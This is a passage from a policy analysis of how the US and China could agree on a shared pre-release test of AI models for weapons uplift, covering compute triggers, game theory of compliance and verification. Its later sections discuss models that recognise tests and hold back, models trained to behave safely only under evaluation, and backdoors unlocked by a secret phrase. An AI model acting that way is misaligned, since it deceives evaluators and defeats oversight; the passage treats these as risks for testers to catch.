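These are scholars' views, and the Chinese government has not adopted them. Still, they weaken the claim that any limit on open-weight releases must be an American idea imposed on China. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to discuss pre-release testing could cite Chinese researchers in support.

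CISS researchers continued to make this argument after the Beijing summit. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026), Xiao calls for joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing. Sun wants China and the United States to develop risk classification and assessment methods that other countries could also accept, and hopes the two will come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

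### A negotiation or an exchange of methods

American commentators disagree about how ambitious the official dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks its goals should include safety agreements that place "some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests the governments could define red lines on subjects such as biosecurity, cyber operations and the theft of models.

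MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they identify, test and reduce a short list of risks, including AI making it easier to create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They borrow the term "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to describe an arrangement in which each country adopts a measure because it considers it sensible, and neither makes its own safety tests conditional on what the other does.

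In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted that control for its own reasons, so it lost nothing by saying so. Agreeing to test AI models before release is harder, because a company that withholds a model may lose customers to a foreign rival that does not. Parallel action by the two governments could spread good testing methods, but it might fail when a government would have to stop a profitable release because of a test result.

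The sharpest difference is over open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint research on making them safer, but warn Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict them. They argue that Beijing would see this as an attempt to weaken its companies, and the Trump administration itself encourages open models. Yet Xiao and Lu both propose safety checks before these models are released. The talks could start with their proposals, so that China could present any resulting rule as its own.

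### American doubts

McGuire has said that China used earlier talks on AI to seek access to chips. MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the Geneva meeting partly supports this. The United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send senior officials together with specialists. That would help, but it would not stop either country from raising other subjects it cares about.

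A strict agenda might keep chip export controls out of the safety talks. In September the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls were not part of the AI discussions. McGuire thinks the two countries could cooperate even under tighter controls, as long as the safety talks leave out chips. His complaint is therefore a reason to separate the two subjects, but it doesn't rule out a common test.

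The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, objects to an agreement on AI because it expects China not to comply. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has claimed that nothing in such an agreement could be verified. The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would avoid the problem because neither side would promise anything that needed checking, but it would not set a binding standard.

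Accusations of copying have added to the distrust. American officials and companies say Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Beijing calls the charge groundless and has threatened to retaliate if Washington punishes Chinese companies. The dispute could also complicate testing. To test a hosted American model properly, a Chinese laboratory would have to send it thousands of difficult questions and record the answers, which an American company might find hard to distinguish from distillation.

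### Chinese doubts

Chinese state media have described American appeals for AI safety as a plan to preserve US dominance. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed calls from American technology leaders to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". American officials' statements give this suspicion some basis. During the Beijing summit, Bessent said that staying ahead of China was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was in the lead. Each side can therefore claim that the other wants safety measures for competitive reasons.

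American chip controls reinforce the suspicion. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage AI's risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. That seems to match what Trump and Bessent have said in public.

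However, American leaders could sincerely hope to stay ahead of China and also fear that terrorists will use a Chinese or American model to make a weapon. A narrow release test would not stop China from building more capable models for medicine, industry or programming. It would check only whether a particular model gives dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction, and the first model to fail might well be American.

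The test could still burden China's AI industry more than America's, because Chinese developers rely more heavily on open-weight models. Stronger safeguards can enable a hosted model that fails the test to pass, but not an open-weight one. American negotiators could more easily answer Beijing's suspicion if they acknowledged the unequal burden and applied the rule just as strictly to American open-weight models.

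Xiao accepts that countries put their own security first, but thinks the shift from "AI safety" to "AI security" at the British and American institutions that would do the testing has weakened international cooperation. She wants governments to define precisely which AI risks are matters of national security. Otherwise almost any AI issue could be treated as one, leaving little that rivals could discuss openly.

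### How warnings could encourage weapons programmes

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, points to another risk for both governments. A state may start or expand a weapons programme because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival has gained a new capability. If it heard repeatedly that AI had made biological weapons easy to develop, it might assume its rival was already using AI to develop them. It could then begin research it called defensive, which the rival might mistake for preparation to attack.

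Release tests could make this worse or better, depending on how governments report them. A headline that a model "passed" a virology test might sound like proof of a weapons capability, even though the model only answered written questions. The same result would cause less alarm if testers also explained that novices using AI had struggled in the laboratory. Officials in the new dialogue could tell each other how they interpret such results before publishing them, and use the incident channel to correct a frightening but mistaken report.

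Another reason to limit the first agreement to threats from non-state actors is that a test of what AI could add to a state's own weapons programme would be the most likely to alarm a rival. The US and China could discuss what a novice can do with a public model without accusing each other of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

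## What a common standard could require, and whether rivals would keep it

Officials in the US–China dialogue would not have to invent a release test. Companies, regulators and researchers have already written most of its parts, though no government has put them together. The smallest standard that the evidence supports has seven requirements:

1. The test covers help with weapons that can cause mass casualties, given to people who are not working for a state.
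2. It applies to every model above a set amount of training computation, and to smaller models that do well on a cheap screening test.
3. Testers draw out the model's full ability, with its refusals removed.
4. The developer shows that uplift stays below an agreed limit, compared with the tools available on a fixed date.
5. Safeguards can rescue a hosted model that fails, but not an open-weight one.
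6. Someone other than the developer runs the test or checks it.
7. Testers repeat the test at regular intervals and after major changes.

Governments already agree on most of the scope. UN Resolution 1540, the Seoul statement, China's AI Safety Governance Framework, the EU's Code of Practice, California's law and the companies' thresholds all deal with biological and chemical weapons. They differ over radiological weapons, which the Seoul statement and Anthropic's current thresholds leave out, and over nuclear weapons, where each government would need its own cleared specialists. A first agreement could therefore start with biological and chemical weapons. It would also need a figure for "mass casualties", and could use either the figure in California's law, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the Amazon study's 100 casualties.

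### Which models to test

The trigger is more contentious, because it decides whose models get tested. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which the group launched in Geneva on 6 July. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the compact would set minimum safeguards against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or permanently escapes human control, without creating a central regulator.

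Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes the compact's five parts. An international accord would define unacceptable uses, and a protocol would set common standards for identifying risky models. Countries would exchange incident reports and set up an insurance facility, whose underwriters would insist on safety standards. Finally, the most dangerous scientific models would need approval from both the developer and an independent body before release.

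According to ICT4Peace, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested at the launch that countries treat a model as high-risk once its training takes 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that governments are already converging on this range. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ as a reference point, and the article places a tier of TC260's framework near that figure.

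The range is not a good trigger for weapons tests, despite the similar numbers. ChinaTalk estimated that the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the compact's range would have covered none of them. It would have covered the biggest American models but missed the open-weight models that attackers can most easily modify. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in conventional arms talks China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. American officials might suspect the same motive here, even though this range comes from Mumbai.

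The GCSP article adds that a model's abilities should be well beyond the previous state of the art. An open-weight model four months behind the best hosted ones would not meet that condition, even though it may be the first dangerous model anyone can download.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that most set the trigger lower. Even the EU's lower figure would miss DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best on some benchmarks in early 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

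| Trigger (operations) | Where it appears | Largest Chinese models | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ to 10²⁴ | Several treaty proposals | Covered | Covered |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Covered | Not covered |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York, the FRONTIER Act, China's draft export list | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | Strategic Foresight Group's compact | Not covered | Not covered |

Developers with less computing power can partly catch up by training on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI thinks this may reduce the computation they need severalfold, and by more if they want only a narrow set of abilities. Someone might therefore build a model that is very good at virology and mediocre at everything else with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

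Computation works best as a first filter, and many of the researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review treat it that way. The European figure would cover the leading models of both countries, and an automated set of biology and chemistry questions could identify smaller models that are unusually skilled in those subjects. The governments would have to keep reviewing both the figure and the questions, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

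### The pass line

The EU's Code, as written, comes closest to requiring full elicitation, because testers must match what a realistic attacker could do. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way, and CAISI tested American models with their filters off. China's compulsory test measures refusals, so China would need a new kind of test.

No government has set a numerical threshold for acceptable uplift. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who should have to prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Righetti, who helped run the 2025 laboratory trial, looks for tests that would persuade policymakers a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted treaty proposals, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

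The fourth requirement takes the second approach. If the two governments decided that a model may not double a novice's chance of success, the models in the 2025 trial would fail, because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. They would pass if the limit were a fivefold increase. The drawback of the stricter limit is that it might delay the release of a capable open-weight model until a much larger trial was done.

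A fixed baseline would stop both countries from citing each other's releases as an excuse. OpenAI's framework already uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and California's law disregards what people can learn from other foundation models. The EU's Code is looser because it lets a developer skip outside evaluation if a similarly safe model has already been through the process.

Developers would object that a 2021 baseline punishes them for offering help that anyone can already get from a downloadable model. The governments could answer by making a fixed list of the open-weight models already public when the agreement begins. A new model could then give as much help as the best model on the list, but no more.

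### Safeguards and testers

The EU's Code expects an open-weight model's safeguards to survive further training, while OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that further training would remove its refusals. Elsewhere, the distinction between hosted and open-weight models is weak or missing. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Hall (2026) argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

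A strict rule for open weights would mainly burden Chinese companies, as would lowering the trigger from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Beijing would want something in return, most obviously proof that America's hosted models face the same test with their filters off. According to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state media said in September that substantive talks could begin only once Washington showed that its safety rules also bind American companies.

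Every major power accepts some role for outside testers, but none has a tester with enough money, expertise and authority. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, puts the American centre's annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers one. In China, many of the best specialists work at research institutes that cannot make a company hand over a model. Chinese regulators have that kind of power and have sent officials to laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

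Retesting has the least support in existing rules. A shared standard could borrow the six-month interval from Anthropic's 2025 policy. It should also require a new test when a developer gives a model important new tools, such as web search. Retesting an open-weight model comes too late to stop its release, but both governments would learn what capabilities attackers already have.

### A worked example of the incentives

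Suppose two states have signed the standard and each has to decide whether to keep it. The numbers are illustrative. Testing models and withholding dangerous ones lowers a state's payoff by 2. If either state lets a dangerous model become public, both lose 10, because an attacker anywhere could use it. A second dangerous model adds nothing to the loss. A state that releases such a model while the other withholds its own also gains g.

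| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −12, B: −10 + g |
| **A does not comply** | A: −10 + g, B: −12 | A: −10, B: −10 |

When g is zero, each state loses 2 if both comply, and a state that broke the agreement would lose 10 instead. If neither complies, each loses 10, and a state that started complying alone would lose 12. Both outcomes are stable because neither state can do better by changing course on its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each state wants to comply as long as it expects the other to.

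In that situation, Greminger (2026), director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, would have a good case for his claim at the compact's launch that a shared perception of threat may be enough for strategic rivals to cooperate. They would still need some way to reassure each other, because if each expected the other to cheat, both would be stuck in the worse outcome.

The gain, g, changes this. A state that breaks the agreement alone ends up with g − 10, instead of losing 2 by keeping it, so it does better by cheating once g is greater than 8. If g is 9, the state that cheats loses 1 and the other loses 12. Both states have the same incentive, and if both cheat, each loses 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both would have been better off complying.

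In practice, g consists of market share, prestige and influence over countries that build on the model. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 53% of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week ending 22 November, or about 111 trillion of 210 trillion. Price explains much of their appeal. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents for a million input tokens, compared with $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but governments notice such figures. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models to counter China.

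Very little of that gain depends on knowing how to make a weapon. Developers choose a model because it is cheap and good at programming. If a company can remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest, g is only the difference in value between the dangerous version and the safe one, which may be small. It would be much larger if removing the knowledge made the model less useful for medicine or chemistry. Research on filtering training data could therefore help bring about an agreement as much as diplomacy could.

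Governments also have to judge how likely a dangerous model is to lead to an attack. If a government thinks there is an even chance, its expected loss falls from 10 to 5, and cheating is worthwhile once g exceeds 3. If it puts the chance at one in five, the expected loss is only 2, and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. Lewis argues that AI makes sophisticated biological weapons easier to design but not easier to use. A government that agreed with him would have less reason to comply, so credible measurements of uplift affect governments' incentives to comply as well as the test itself.

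Rivals meet this choice again with each new model, which helps. Suppose a single breach ended the agreement for good, and let δ be how much a state values the next round compared with the present one. Cheating then pays only if

g > 8 ÷ (1 − δ)

With δ at one half, the gain would have to exceed 16. This assumes that future cooperation would still be worth something. If the first breach gave everyone a sufficiently dangerous model, the agreement might have little left to protect.

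### How a lag changes the sums

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the leading state gains 1 for each month until its rival can release a similar model. Over seven months it gains 7, which is not enough to make cheating worthwhile, but over 14 months it gains 14. The trailing state would gain less by cheating, because its rival already has a comparable model and can release it immediately.

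If the leading country had to test its models for longer than its rival, it would lose some of its lead. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, warned in June that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. He was arguing against compulsory approval of American models, and his argument holds for a rule that binds only one country. If America and China both spent two months testing, the gap between them would stay the same.

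A lag gives the leader only a weak reason to comply alone. If it withholds a dangerous model and its rival publishes an equivalent seven months later, defenders have had seven months to prepare. But complying lowers the leader's payoff by 2 and means giving up a gain of 7, so the preparation would have to prevent more than 9 of the 10 it would otherwise lose. That would be hard even with software repairs, and harder with defences against a new pathogen.

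### Sacks's objection

In September, Sacks rejected commitments from China for a different reason, telling Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," the Associated Press reported. He had been more open to talks in May, when he thought the two countries might agree on cyber standards because neither wants "rogue actors" to use AI for dangerous purposes, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*.

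He raised this objection in an argument about slowing the development of advanced AI, where it is strongest because a training run takes place inside a data centre that a rival cannot enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors. The checks it discusses include counting chips in person and repeating computations to confirm what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance.

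Checking a release is much easier because the model is public. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without Beijing's permission, and a laboratory in Shanghai could do the same with gpt-oss. A tester could also record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file changes. Anyone who downloaded the model could then confirm that it was the version that passed.

The weakness is that a rival usually gets the weights when everyone else does and may need months to find a breach. By then no one can recall the model, and both states have already suffered the loss of 10. The prospect of being caught might still deter a government that values its reputation or future cooperation.

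A waiting period would help more than a harsher penalty. Developers could offer a model as a hosted service first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, and give foreign testers proper access before publishing the weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that Washington and Beijing notify each other before major training runs and deployments, and make confidential disclosures every year without handing over weights or algorithms.

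The compact would go further by requiring an independent body to approve the most dangerous scientific models. Neither government is likely to give its rival such a veto, because the rival could use it to delay a competing product. A right to test a model and object before its release is weaker but more realistic. The parties would need to agree in advance on a longer wait for models that raise doubts in quick automated tests.

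Sacks's argument is stronger for hosted models, because foreign testers can normally test them only with the filters on and a company can change them the next day. But most of the leading hosted models are American, so the difficulty of checking them is a bigger problem for Beijing than for Washington.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

To test a hosted model fully, a foreign government would need access that the developer has good reason to refuse. The government would also want to keep its test questions secret, partly because good questions about weapons can be dangerous. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do badly on them, or to behave safely only during the test.

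*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of one solution by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them.
2. Both sides approved the code, which Anthropic could read. It could not read the questions.
3. The organisation OpenMined put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into.
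4. The enclave ran the test and produced certificates proving that it had used only the approved code.

After setup, the test took less than two hours. But it was a rehearsal, using a model and questions that were already public. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and current models are vastly larger. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a similar system that several parties could verify at once, which an international test would need.

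Unlike Anthropic and the British institute, rivals would have trouble trusting the same hardware. American companies design most of the advanced chips with these features, and Chinese officials would have to believe that the chips had no backdoor. Each side might insist on its own hardware, which the other would then suspect. They could run the same test on both systems and investigate if the results differed, though the developer would have to trust both systems with the model's weights.

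Secure hardware is also better suited to fixed tests than to tests in which an expert plays an attacker. It can run a set list of questions and release only a score, but the expert has to read each answer before choosing the next question, and so would see some of the information the model can provide. The two governments should also limit how many times a developer can submit a model for testing, because one that could submit hundreds of slightly different models would gradually learn what the hidden test measures.

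### Models that hide what they can do

A low score proves little if the model recognised the test and held back. China's framework and the EU's Code both mention this danger, so the two sides at least agree that it exists. The *International Agreements on AI Safety* review quotes Britain's institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

Testers have the best chance of finding a hidden ability in an open-weight model because they can train it further on related but harmless tasks. If its score on the weapons test then jumps, that could mean it had the ability all along. Testers can also question copies of the model under conditions that look like ordinary use. For hosted models, a standard would have to require the developer to allow the same kind of training, perhaps inside secure hardware. A model whose results change sharply between test conditions should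 not pass until the testers can explain why.

None of this would reliably catch a developer that had trained a model to reveal an ability only after a secret phrase. Such a model could pass every test and then become dangerous when someone published the phrase. The agreement should therefore treat deliberate concealment as a breach, whatever the model's test scores.

### Leaving out state weapons programmes

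The major powers would probably never sign a standard that didn't exempt state programmes, since each might see the others' questions about its defence scientists as espionage. Resolution 1540 avoided this problem by focusing on non-state actors.

The exemption should cover a state's private work with models, whoever built them. A ministry could study dangerous models on its own secure computers without reporting them under this agreement. If it or a state-owned company released one to the public, the model would have to pass the same test as any other. Otherwise a government could label a commercial model "defensive research" and avoid the test. The exemption would not affect the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on biological weapons.

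A test of how much a model helps novices would miss some of the danger from states. A public model that offers little to a beginner might still greatly help a government laboratory that already has equipment and trained staff. Adding a test of how much it helps experts would catch more of this danger, but the parties would have to reveal what their experts can already do.

Outsiders also could not easily tell a weapons programme from a medical one by watching how it uses AI because, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intentions. The article also warns that if the United States pursues AI superiority and shuts China out of it, Beijing might revise its view of America's intentions on biological weapons. A release standard that ignored state programmes would not remove that suspicion, but it could reduce it a little if both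 sides saw that the rule was aimed at terrorists and applied equally to their companies.

### Releases from third countries

China and the United States could keep every promise and still face a dangerous model from somewhere else. In the worked example, let q be the chance that this happens. Each state then expects to lose 2 + 10q if both comply, and cheating pays once

g > 8 − 10q

If q is 0.3, the gain needed to justify cheating falls from 8 to 5. If q reaches 0.8, any gain justifies it. The agreement would therefore become less stable as more countries learned to build such models, even if the two main parties trusted each other completely.

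Lewis thinks every additional participant makes a deal harder to reach, and that the United Nations is the wrong place to begin. The two governments could agree on the test first and then bring in their partners. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates are among nine countries that joined the United States in a November declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Washington could approach that group, although the declaration does not cover release tests and China's Foreign Ministry responded to it by criticising closed groupings. Beijing could make the same offer through its own organisation, WAICO, so that the two rival groups use one test without joining each other.

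The Strategic Foresight Group also proposes what it calls demand-side governance, in which a country that imports AI sets safety conditions for any model sold or used there, through public purchasing, certification or insurance. Brazil or South Africa could do this without building a frontier model. A developer that wanted to do business in those markets would have a reason to take the test.

This is one of the compact's more useful ideas, but it would affect companies more than attackers. A terrorist can copy uncertified weights from an unofficial site. Importing countries could still press large download sites and cloud companies to refuse untested models, which would make those models harder to find and less profitable to publish.

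### Sharing results without sharing the danger

Governments need to compare test results without giving away instructions. Under one arrangement, only the developer and its own government would receive the details, governments would share scores and margins of error with each other, and the verdict would be public. The developer could then fix the model, and a rival government could judge whether the test was serious, without the public learning anything that would help an attacker. For an open-weight model already in circulation, even the verdict might have to stay private for a while.

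*Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) finds that countries are most likely to cooperate soon on incident reporting, shared categories of risk and help for countries with less expertise, because these don't require sharing sensitive details. Shared categories would let Chinese and American testers know they mean the same thing by "novice" or "failed safeguard".

The compact's incident exchange is more ambitious and would include near misses, vulnerabilities and red-team findings. The GCSP article suggests reporting within about 72 hours and counts the failure of biological safeguards as an incident. That definition would probably cover some of the misuse Anthropic found in 2026, which California's law would not. But a red team's full findings could show others how to get past the safeguards. The first report should cover what kind of safeguard failed, on which model and whether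 the developer has fixed it, but leave out the prompts.

The official channel is not ready for even that much. In mid-November VOA reported that the emergency mechanism was not yet operating and that the two countries had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Yang describes the channel as an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the dialogue as a confidence-building measure because it has no means of verification or enforcement.

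Washington would also have trouble using the channel to warn Beijing about problems such as failed tests, because it might not know about them. According to Delo, no federal law requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous abilities in their models.
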